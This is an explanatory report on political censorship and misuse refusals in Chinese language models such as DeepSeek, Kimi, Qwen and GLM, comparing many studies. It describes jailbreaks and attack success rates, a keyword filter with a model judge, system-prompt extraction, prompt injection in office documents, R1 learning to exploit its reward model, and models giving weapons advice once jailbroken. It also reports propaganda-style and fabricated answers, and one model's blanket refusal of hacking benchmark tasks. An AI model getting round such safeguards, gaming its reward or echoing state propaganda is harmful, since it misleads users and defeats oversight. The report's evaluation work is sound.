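# Political refusals and misuse refusals in Chinese language models

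## What a refusal is and how a developer produces one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, refuse some requests. Developers commonly train their models to refuse to help with fraud or bomb-making, and Chinese law also requires developers in China to keep certain political content out of their services. Critics often complain that Chinese models refuse to discuss Chinese politics but help with weapons, cyberattacks or self-harm.

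The criticism took its familiar form in late January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. R1 has open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. On 31 January, researchers from the American networking and security company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had complied with all 50 harmful test prompts. A few days earlier, Ian Webster, co-founder of the model-testing software company Promptfoo, had reported in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* that R1 censored about 85% of 1,360 prompts on subjects such as Taiwanese independence and the Cultural Revolution.

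The popular contrast between these two numbers is not a reliable guide to DeepSeek's priorities, because they come from different kinds of tests on different subjects. Cisco's team attacked R1 with a program that searches for ways past its safeguards, while Webster's 85% comes from asking plainly. Webster then attacked the political restrictions too, found them easy to bypass, and called the censorship "brittle".

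### Four kinds of reply

A *political refusal* is a model's explicit refusal of a request because its subject is politically sensitive, which in this report mostly means sensitive in China. Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025) records a typical example. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, DeepSeek's chatbot replied, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

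A *misuse refusal* is an explicit refusal given because the answer could help someone cause serious harm. For example, a user asks for a fake bank login page that collects passwords, and the model replies that it will not help with fraud.

*Deflection* is a fluent reply that withholds the requested help without saying so. A model asked how to organise a street protest might instead describe the city's parks or recommend writing to the local government.

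An *official-line answer* responds to a political question by repeating the Chinese government's position. In an example from Webster's article, R1 was asked how to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. Its reply began by calling China "a unified multi-ethnic country" and went on to reject Taiwanese independence. The Washington Times (2025) noted that the reply repeated a Chinese Foreign Ministry talking point almost word for word.

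A reply can fall under more than one of these headings. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report on propaganda in Chinese chatbots, describes two attempts to ask DeepSeek why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison. Both replies gave the official line, praising China's "independent judiciary" and warning against disinformation, and both deflected the question, never mentioning Zhang by name.

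These distinctions affect how many refusals a study counts. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies replies by what they deliver, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then help anyway, or do the reverse. A reply can comply fully, partly or not at all, and non-compliance can be explicit or implicit. Under that scheme, the Tiananmen and Taiwan replies both fail to comply, but only the Tiananmen reply is an explicit refusal. Webster counted both kinds together, having noticed that R1's stock political replies lacked the reasoning it normally prints before an answer, and scored every reply without reasoning as a refusal. TechCrunch later wrote that R1 "refuses to answer 85% of questions" on politically controversial subjects. That figure is the share of stock replies, which included an unknown number of official-line answers.

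A count of refusals can also miss answers that leave out or distort information. *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study of how users react to refusals, describes a kind of partial compliance in which the model gives general information that nobody could act on and doesn't signal that it is holding back. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish "hard" censorship, where a model refuses or gives a placeholder, from "soft" censorship, where it answers but leaves out facts that most other models mention. Across the 14 models they examined, a provider's models usually showed only one of the two. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of political restriction in DeepSeek's model, likewise counts both refusals and biased or misleading answers as censorship.

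### Where a refusal can arise

A developer can restrict a model through the text it learns from, the training that follows, the instructions a service gives it, and the filters around it.

A language model first learns from an enormous body of documents, and the earliest step a developer can take is to remove documents on a dangerous subject before training. Strictly, this does not produce a refusal, because the model may still try to answer but lacks the knowledge to do so well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several small models from scratch on text without material relevant to biological weapons. Their strictest filter discarded 8 to 9% of documents, and the resulting models knew much less about the removed subject, with no measurable loss elsewhere. The models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt,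 for example through a search tool. Such gaps in knowledge can also arise without the developer deciding to create them. Vagrant Gautam, a computational linguist, told TechCrunch that a model which has seen little Chinese-language criticism of the Chinese government is less likely to write any.

Next comes post-training, in which the developer teaches the model how to respond and what to refuse. One common technique is to show it example requests with suitable replies. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explains how this worked for R1. The company collected 106,000 prompts with replies that carried the label "safe" or "unsafe", and trained a second model, a reward model, to tell them apart. During reinforcement learning R1 wrote a group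 of replies to each prompt, and each reply received an advantage score:

advantage = (reward of this reply − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose R1 writes sixteen replies to a request for a phishing page, and three of them are refusals. If the reward model rates those three as safe and the others as unsafe, the refusals score above the group's average, and training shifts the model towards replies like them. Training would produce political refusals in the same way if the labels marked political answers as unsafe. What a model learns to refuse therefore depends on the guidelines behind the labels. DeepSeek applied these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because longer training against a reward model tended to teach R1 to exploit the scoring.

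A company that offers a finished model through an app or a programming interface can add a system prompt, a block of instructions that the service places before the user's message. The instructions can include subjects for the model to avoid. Users do not normally see the system prompt, but researchers extracted DeepSeek's in early 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*.

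The outermost point is the filter, a separate program that inspects what the user sends, what the model writes, or both, and blocks whatever breaks its rules. DeepSeek's official service compares each user message with a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the message and R1's reply to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with written safety standards, and uses V3's judgement to decide whether to retract the exchange. The standards cover weapons, cybercrime and self-harm, and they also require replies to comply with "local policies, laws, and regulations", so one filter can produce both political and misuse refusals. The German broadcaster DW saw something like this when it asked DeepSeek's chatbot about Tiananmen in Chinese and in English. Each time, the chatbot began an answer, stopped, and replaced it with a suggestion to change the subject.

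Outsiders can sometimes guess which of these mechanisms produced a refusal. Noels and colleagues reason that an error message, or the same sentence given in response to many different prompts, probably comes from a filter, while a refusal whose wording varies probably comes from the model's training. This is only a rule of thumb, because training can also teach a model to repeat a stock phrase.

Only some of these restrictions come with a model's open weights. The weights reflect gaps in the training text and whatever post-training taught, but the system prompt and the filters stay with the hosted service, and anyone who runs the model independently has to rebuild them or do without. In a small experiment by Fortune (2025), a reduced version of R1 running on a laptop answered questions about the Tiananmen massacre and, unlike the online service, about Xi Jinping, though it balked when asked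 whether Xi had done anything bad. The lack of filters may not fully explain the difference, because the laptop was also running a different model. DeepSeek made its reduced versions by training Qwen and Llama models, from Alibaba and Meta, on R1's output.

Some restrictions contained in a model's weights are more durable than others. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps or fewer consistently undo existing post-training safeguards. Their own models, which were trained without the dangerous text, resisted further training for up to 10,000 steps.

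### Direct requests, jailbreaks and attack success rate

A *direct request* is one made without trying to get around the model's safeguards. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model do what it would refuse if asked directly. The *attack success rate* is the share of requests for which a jailbreak gets the model to provide the forbidden help. If testers try jailbreaks on 50 requests and 13 succeed, the rate is 26%.

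That was the score of OpenAI's o1 in the Cisco test. The other models, apart from R1, scored between 36% and 96%. Futurism pointed out that the model at 96%, Meta's Llama 3.1, was American. The test used 50 prompts, so Llama and R1 differed by two. R1 did worst, but weak resistance to jailbreaks was not limited to Chinese developers.

The prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built to make such tests comparable. It covers cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment, misinformation and copyright. Of its 400 text prompts, 100 ask for copyrighted material. DeepSeek-AI says R1 scored poorly on the full collection partly because of requests for song lyrics. A high HarmBench score is therefore weaker evidence that a model refuses requests about weapons than it seems.

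Comparisons between separate tests are riskier still. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attacks, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack was counted as succeeding on a request if any of 392 replies contained the forbidden help, while the second was allowed only one reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of containing the help, the chance that at least one of 392 does is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The judge, usually another model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful, can also distort the result. In one of the paper's worked examples, two systems both give harmful replies 50% of the time. A judge that is right 80% of the time for both scores them at 60% and 46% on average, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

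Other tests of R1 show that results depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-AI asked it 1,120 questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, first directly and then with jailbreaks. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Unicom asked it risky questions directly in Chinese.

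| Test of R1 | Subject | How testers asked | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webster | Chinese politics | Directly | Replies with no reasoning trace | About 85% |
| Cisco | HarmBench prompts | With jailbreaks | Prompts for which a jailbreak worked | 100% |
| DeepSeek-AI | Discrimination, crime, harm, ethics | Directly | Unsafe replies | 25.2%; 8.5% with the service's filter |
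| DeepSeek-AI | The same | With jailbreaks | Unsafe replies | 85.9%; 4.3% with the filter |
| Zhang and colleagues | Discrimination, "violation of values" | Directly, in Chinese | Refusals | 67.6% |

DeepSeek's figures are the most informative because its tests changed one condition at a time. Without its filter, R1 gave unsafe replies to direct questions about as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o (25.2% against 22.0%). Under jailbreaks, R1's rate rose to 85.9%, against 30.4% for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o's results include whatever filters OpenAI runs. R1's main weakness in early 2025 was therefore its vulnerability to jailbreaks, and DeepSeek's filter hid most of that weakness from users of the official service. Anyone who downloaded the weights did not get that protection. The same test shows that a model can refuse rarely without giving much harmful help. The unfiltered R1 refused only 5.6% of the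 direct questions, but most of its other replies were safe ones that discussed the subject with a warning.

The China Unicom result is weak evidence against Cisco's. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful replies among R1's answers to the questions it was supposed to refuse, but those questions concerned discrimination and "violation of values", a heading from a Chinese government standard, and did not test help with weapons or hacking as such. R1 refused 94% of the questions on values and only 32% of those on discrimination. The paper also includes a reply in which R1 suggests ways to bring about age discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with a harm rate of zero.

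### The claim to be tested

The common view of Chinese models combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that their political refusals are reliable. For R1, this was roughly true of plain questions, if answers that repeat the official line count as refusals, but false under attack. The second is that their misuse refusals are weak, but the early results depend heavily on whether the tester used a jailbreak and whether a filter was running. The third is that the difference between the two shows what developers train for. This is an inference about training, and refusals that come from a filter or a system prompt give it little support.

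## How Chinese models handle politically sensitive questions

Most Chinese models withhold information about Chinese politics, but fewer of them do so by refusing to answer than critics often suggest. The most detailed count of refusals is in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), which put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five from elsewhere.

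### How often the models refuse

Every question asks the model to "tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation. Pan and Xu took their subjects from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model all 145 questions in 100 separate conversations, shuffling the order every time, which makes 14,500 replies per model (fewer for Baidu's Ernie Bot). A reply counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a stock phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". These are the results for questions in Chinese:

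| Model | Origin | Year | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% | 8–9% |
| Llama 2 (two versions) | US | 2023 | 1.3% and 2.8% | Not measured |
| GPT-4 | US | 2023 | About 2% | About 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 2023 | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | US | 2025 | 0% | 8% |

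The Chinese models refused far more often than the American ones, but not reliably. Thirty of the 145 questions cover less sensitive subjects. Even if both BaiChuan and DeepSeek had answered all of those, BaiChuan would have refused only about 76% of the remaining 115, and DeepSeek about 46%.

Refusals also depended on the subject. According to the supplement to Pan and Xu, BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements such as the Tiananmen protests, followed by questions about ethnic issues in Xinjiang and Tibet. It rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders, government policies and historical events. The order was much the same for the other Chinese models.

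Pan and Xu used the 30 less sensitive questions to test other explanations for the gap. Chinese models might refuse more because they are technically weaker, because they learned from different text, or because Chinese customers want different things. If any of these explained the gap, Chinese models should also refuse more on mild subjects, which included Xi Jinping, the Charity Law, the 1911 Revolution and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They chose these subjects by judgement and then checked that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information about them. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these questions than of the more sensitive ones, and the gap with other models was much smaller.

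This is good evidence that the refusals follow political sensitivity, but it does not show that the models discuss the milder subjects openly. A question about Xi counts as less sensitive because the government has publicised its own account of him, which a model can repeat.

Pan and Xu compared existing models and did not run an experiment on regulation, so they cannot show that Chinese rules produced the refusals. They allow that training data and engineering choices contribute. ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models, and the version they tested came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. The timing hints at an effect of regulation, but ChatGLM's academic origins might explain the difference just as well.

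Pan and Xu tested the models through programming interfaces, so they could have missed filters that developers add to their apps. When they tried Ernie Bot by hand, some prompts ended the conversation and erased it. The study was published in February 2026, but Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023 and three of the four Chinese models date from that year, so the results are a poor guide to the models people use now.

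### Answers that withhold without refusing

Pan and Xu also checked whether the answers were right. They called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. An answer about the reporter Gao Yu, for example, had to state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The failures took three forms:

- **Refutation** disputes the premise of the question. When the researchers asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist.
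- **Avoidance** leaves out the central fact. A reply about internet censorship omitted the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and explained that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law".
- **Fabrication** replaces the facts with invented ones. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

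Refutation and avoidance can both produce answers that follow the official line. Fabrication is harder to interpret, because models also make up facts about subjects their training barely covered. Even the American models, which were not subject to Chinese rules, gave completely inaccurate answers 6 to 10% of the time.

Counting these errors as well as refusals, DeepSeek failed to provide the basic facts in roughly 50 to 58% of its replies, compared with 36% for refusals alone. The range depends on whether the 22% inaccuracy rate is a share of answers or of all replies. The two rates can be combined because Pan and Xu evidently did not count most refusals as inaccurate answers, since BaiChuan refused 60% of the time and was inaccurate only 8% of the time.

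Among the newest Chinese models, answers that follow the government's official line seem to be more common than refusals. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the model-testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed Beijing's official positions instead. Some replies were openly critical of China. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, began its answer with "Yes" and said that the United Nations and others had documented the violations extensively.

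Ozerov's measure, "pro-China lean", covers answers that agree with official narratives, present the Chinese government in a positive light by Western liberal-democratic standards, or favour government authority. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an answer is false or leaves something out.

A benchmark that the German company Aleph Alpha published on 28 September 2026 also found both refusals and answers that followed the official line. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news article, Aleph Alpha put 967 hand-picked questions to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Its scoring system rated 17 to 41% of their answers as balanced. The rest repeated state doctrine, evaded the question or refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. The system rated 70% of answers from Anthropic's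 Claude Sonnet 5 as balanced, and 92% of those from the French model Mistral Small.

Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in making Chinese competitors look bad. But it published its method and sample replies, and its result for DeepSeek agrees with Ozerov's. In one example, its testers asked Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States. The answer began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's management of the internet.

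Official-line answers also appear on subjects less well known than Tiananmen or Taiwan. In July 2025, China had a scandal over lead poisoning in hundreds of children who had eaten food containing industrial pigments. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that DeepSeek began its reply to a question about the scandal with "the government's priority is to protect people's lives and health", and was equally vague when asked who was responsible.

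### Language, stated location and use as an agent

Many Chinese models follow the official line more often in Chinese than in English. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it measured the percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that each reply agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, similar to the figure for DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic.

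CAISI describes these scores as levels of censorship, but they measure the share of talking points a model agrees with, not how often it refuses. A model could score 26% by agreeing with about a quarter of the talking points on every question, or with all of them on about a quarter of the questions, so the score doesn't mean that 26% of the replies were propaganda.

Most other tests found an effect in the same direction. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty and found that 15 took a different position depending on the language, and that the problems were particularly severe in Chinese models. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and so has a political stake in the subject. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than in English,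 Russian or Spanish, though the differences were much larger in Chinese models.

In Pan and Xu's study, models also refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The study's translations may have hidden part of the language effect, because the English wording is sometimes blunter. For example, one question refers to the "June Fourth incident" in Chinese and to the "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English.

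One likely cause is the text models learn from. Fortune (2026) reported on a *Nature* study that found evidence that material from Chinese state-controlled media enters training data and influences answers about China. American companies train on some of the same material, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese.

A model may also infer its user's location from the language used and adjust its answer accordingly. Ozerov tested this by adding a system prompt saying the model was working inside a company in a particular country. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the prompt named mainland China instead of the United States. Stated location can therefore affect answers on its own, though the training text may matter as well.

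Asking in English does not reliably avoid the restrictions. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports on tests of more than 100 prompts covering about 30 topics, and concludes that changing the language did not help. *Model Audit*, an online follow-up to the *Nature* study, compares nine commercial models' answers to 828 political questions in Chinese and English. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China differed relatively little between the languages because its English answers were already strongly favourable. In English, it described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", the Party's own term.

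How a model is used also affects its answers to politically sensitive questions. Ozerov ran Chinese models inside agent harnesses, programs that let a model carry out tasks such as writing and testing code. Refusals, official-line answers and pro-China lean typically decreased. The results do not establish why, but one possibility is that developers teach political restrictions mainly through chat-style examples, and this training carries over poorly to other settings. Requiring yes-or-no answers also changed the results, sometimes substantially, and more of the models' reasoning was about what they were expected to do in the test. A rate measured in one format may therefore not hold in another.

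### Questions about other countries

The restrictions can also affect answers about countries other than China. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, on topics ranging from food and geography to press freedom and political opposition. CEIAS asked the questions in English in early April 2026 and in Mandarin at the end of the month.

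Anthropic's Claude then scored each reply from 0 to 3 according to how far China had displaced the country in the question. A score of 2 meant that China had displaced it in a substantial part of the answer, and a 3 meant that the reply barely mentioned the country in the question and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. Liu and co-authors used a similar design, a referent swap, but measured refusals.

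Leaving out Taiwan, 551 of the 5,760 English replies (about 10%) scored 2 or 3. When CEIAS asked Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order, the reply soon turned to the leadership of the Communist Party of China and to building "a community with a shared future for mankind". CEIAS found that the topic triggered this behaviour, whether or not the country was friendly to China. Questions about food, geography and most economic subjects produced normal answers.

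The four models behaved very differently. The table gives the share of replies that scored 2 or 3:

| Model | Ten most affected topics, in English | The same topics, in Mandarin | All 40 questions about Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% | 97.5% |

Qwen scores low on foreign politics overall, but it is strict about Taiwan. When CEIAS asked in English about each country's policy towards Taiwan, 86% of Qwen's replies scored 2 or 3, the highest share of any model. That topic alone accounts for more than half of Qwen's 14%. Even when asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began its reply by stating that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China".

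These figures are approximate. CEIAS asked each question only once per language and used an AI judge to score the answers. It accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. The Taiwan-policy question is especially hard to score because many governments officially accept Beijing's position, so the judge could have mistaken an accurate description of their policy for Chinese propaganda. The increase between English and Mandarin is more convincing for three of the models, since CEIAS used the same questions and scoring scale in both languages. CEIAS attributes the spillover to China's AI rules, but its experiment did not test this.

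### Political restrictions in models from other countries

Some American models also refuse political requests about China. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models, most of them American. The Board asked them for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about countries that do not.

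The averages also hide large differences between models. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, xAI's Grok 4 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for flyers, while Claude, Llama and DeepSeek contributed most to the gap. When asked for a flyer about Xi Jinping, some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause.

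This is consistent with Pan and Xu's finding that the American models they tested refused less than 3% of questions, because Pan and Xu asked for information, while the Board asked for protest material. A model may explain what happened in Tiananmen Square but decline to write a flyer attacking Xi.

The language used also affects the answers of at least one European developer's models. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, collected more than 4,400 answers from models that European companies offer. Mistral Medium denied that there were camps in Xinjiang or simply answered "no" in 69 of 70 replies in Chinese, but in none of its replies in French or English. In Chinese, the newer Mistral Large 4 refused to write a tribute to the victims of the Tiananmen massacre, sometimes citing Chinese law.

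A model may pick up the Chinese Communist Party line when developers train it on another model's output. Jarvis AI reports that Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 followed the Party line in 17% of its answers to Aleph Alpha's questions. Aleph Alpha linked this to about 3,500 examples from DeepSeek and Qwen among the model's 9.3 million training examples. This explanation is plausible, but Aleph Alpha has not shown that those examples caused the answers.

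### Differences between developers

DeepSeek's models fit the popular description of a Chinese model most closely. They became more restrictive over several versions in 2024 and 2025. The China Media Project (2025), a research group, put about 50 sensitive questions to them in Chinese. The share of questions answered completely fell from 52% for V3 (December 2024) to 30% for R1 (January 2025) and 2% for the updated R1-0528. Most of R1-0528's other replies were evasive, and many read like statements from Party representatives. DeepSeek's 2026 models refuse more openly, and their English answers also favour Beijing.

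Moonshot's Kimi models mainly answer politically sensitive questions with the official line, much more often in Chinese than in English. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with only 7% of Party talking points in CAISI's English test, but the later K2.5 inserted Chinese positions into 41% of its English replies on the topics most affected in CEIAS's test. CAISI and CEIAS measured different things, so these figures do not show that Kimi became more restricted.

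Alibaba's Qwen restricts discussion of Taiwan especially tightly. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Qwen also does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

Zhipu's GLM is the hardest to characterise. GLM-5 rarely brought up China when CEIAS asked in English about other countries, and GLM-5.3 Flash criticised China's human rights record. Yet Mendès France, who asked about subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Tibet, classed 47% of GLM's English replies and 64% of its Chinese ones as propaganda or refusals. Differences between versions may explain these results, but the questions also differed. A model can discuss political opposition in Kenya freely and still restrict what it writes about Tibet. Pan and Xu's figures from 2023 for Ernie Bot and BaiChuan are too old to support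 a conclusion about current versions.

Comparing refusal rates alone would miss most of these differences. In *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions in at least one language and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%, but V4 Pro's answers were the most favourable to China of any model in the comparison, in both languages. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions. *Model Audit* covers the leaders and institutions of six countries, while Aleph Alpha's 967 questions were all on subjects that are sensitive in China. V4 Pro refused about two thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions.

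## How Chinese models handle weapons, cyberattack and self-harm requests

Recent Chinese models refuse most openly malicious requests. When the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, the model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. The same model refused about two thirds of Aleph Alpha's political questions. The evidence suggests that Chinese models comply more readily when the user adds a jailbreak or when the request states no bad purpose.

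An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a program do something its owner did not intend. A user might ask for one to break into a hospital's computers, which is openly malicious, or put that same request inside a jailbreak. A user might also ask for a working exploit for a known web browser flaw without saying why. This is a *dual-use request*, one whose answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, because security staff write exploits to find out how serious a flaw is and criminals write them to break in.

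Researchers have tested models from three Chinese developers in at least two of these situations. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released in June 2026 by Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad. FAR.AI published its DeepSeek results in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) and its results for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on a series of hacking tasks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

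| Model | Openly malicious requests, asked directly | The same kind of request under a jailbreak | Hacking tasks done as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Refused most | Refused most | Refused none of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Refused all | Helped with 98–100% | Not tested |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Helped with 0.3% | Helped with up to 99.4% | Refused none |

### Openly malicious requests

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 is the most useful of these because it put the same model in all three situations. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, such as planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and evading common defences. Each request stated a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking questions are dual-use and it is hard to say whether a model should refuse them.

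Another AI model graded whether each reply complied fully. A model can agree to help but provide nothing useful, so CAISI also measured how detailed each reply was by checking what share of a list of relevant keywords it contained. GLM-5.2 complied fully with a low percentage of the requests.

This contradicts the popular claim for plain requests about hacking, but the evidence is limited. With 30 requests, a single reply changes the rate by more than three percentage points. The grading also counted only full compliance, so partial help would not have raised the rate. The keyword measure partly makes up for this.

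FAR.AI found a similar pattern for weapons as well as hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro's perfect score covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Kimi K3.1 Pro almost always refused direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

### The same requests under a jailbreak

CAISI then repeated its 30 requests with jailbreaks. It tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks on each model and reported the results for the one that worked best. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the best jailbreak tended to make its replies less detailed.

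The result probably overstates how well GLM-5.2 would resist a determined attacker. CAISI chose one jailbreak per model and applied it to every request, but an attacker with a single question could try all 30 jailbreaks on it or write a new one. Still, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested.

GLM-5.2 also did well on a related test, in which the attacker is someone other than the user. CAISI had models work as office assistants and hid malicious instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents they read. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The test measures security rather than misuse refusals, but it is further evidence that Zhipu's model is hard to manipulate in some ways.

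DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked all the direct requests that Struppek and colleagues tried, but their attacks got past its safeguards on 98 to 100% of requests in every subject they tested. The quickest of the three attacks took about 15 minutes of effort and the slowest about two and a half hours. The quickest was a jailbreak that someone had already shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4 Pro without any changes.

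Jailbreaks can make a model less capable, so a high success rate may overstate the danger. But V4 Pro kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken.

The BBC reported in September 2026 that the security company Mindgard had jailbroken two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, into giving advice on biological weapons and assassinations (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*). Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests, according to a news article based on the BBC's report (*Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits*, 2026). These statements could both be true, since a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, refused nearly every direct request in FAR.AI's test but gave harmful help with nearly every request under the most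 successful attack.

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, did not repeat GLM-5.2's good result. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, so independent replication would be valuable.

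Zhipu disputes that it released GLM-5.3 carelessly. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that the company had added several layers of protection, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Normally, only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

GLM-5.3 may be easier to jailbreak than GLM-5.2, or Anthropic may have used better attacks. CAISI and Anthropic used different attacks and tasks, and an attack success rate depends on both.

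### Hacking tasks with no stated bad purpose

GLM-5.2 stopped refusing when CAISI gave it practical tasks. CAISI used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In each task, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It works as an agent, using tools over up to 300 messages.

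CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused to continue or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused.

Ten tasks can rule out frequent refusals but not occasional ones. If GLM-5.2 refused a fifth of such tasks at random, it would refuse none of the ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If it refused half, the chance would be about 0.1%.

CAISI's explanation is that GLM-5.2's safeguards respond to openly malicious wording and do not fully prevent help with hacking when that wording is absent. This is plausible, but the 30 malicious requests were also single messages, while the exploit tasks were long jobs that the model carried out with tools. Ozerov found that Chinese models' political restrictions also tended to weaken in agent harnesses, so the format may explain part of the change. Adding a malicious purpose to the same exploit tasks would help separate the two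 explanations.

The nonprofit SaferAI also found a Chinese model willing to do hacking work. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. This is the sharpest contrast with an American model in any of these tests, though The Next Web's account is second-hand.

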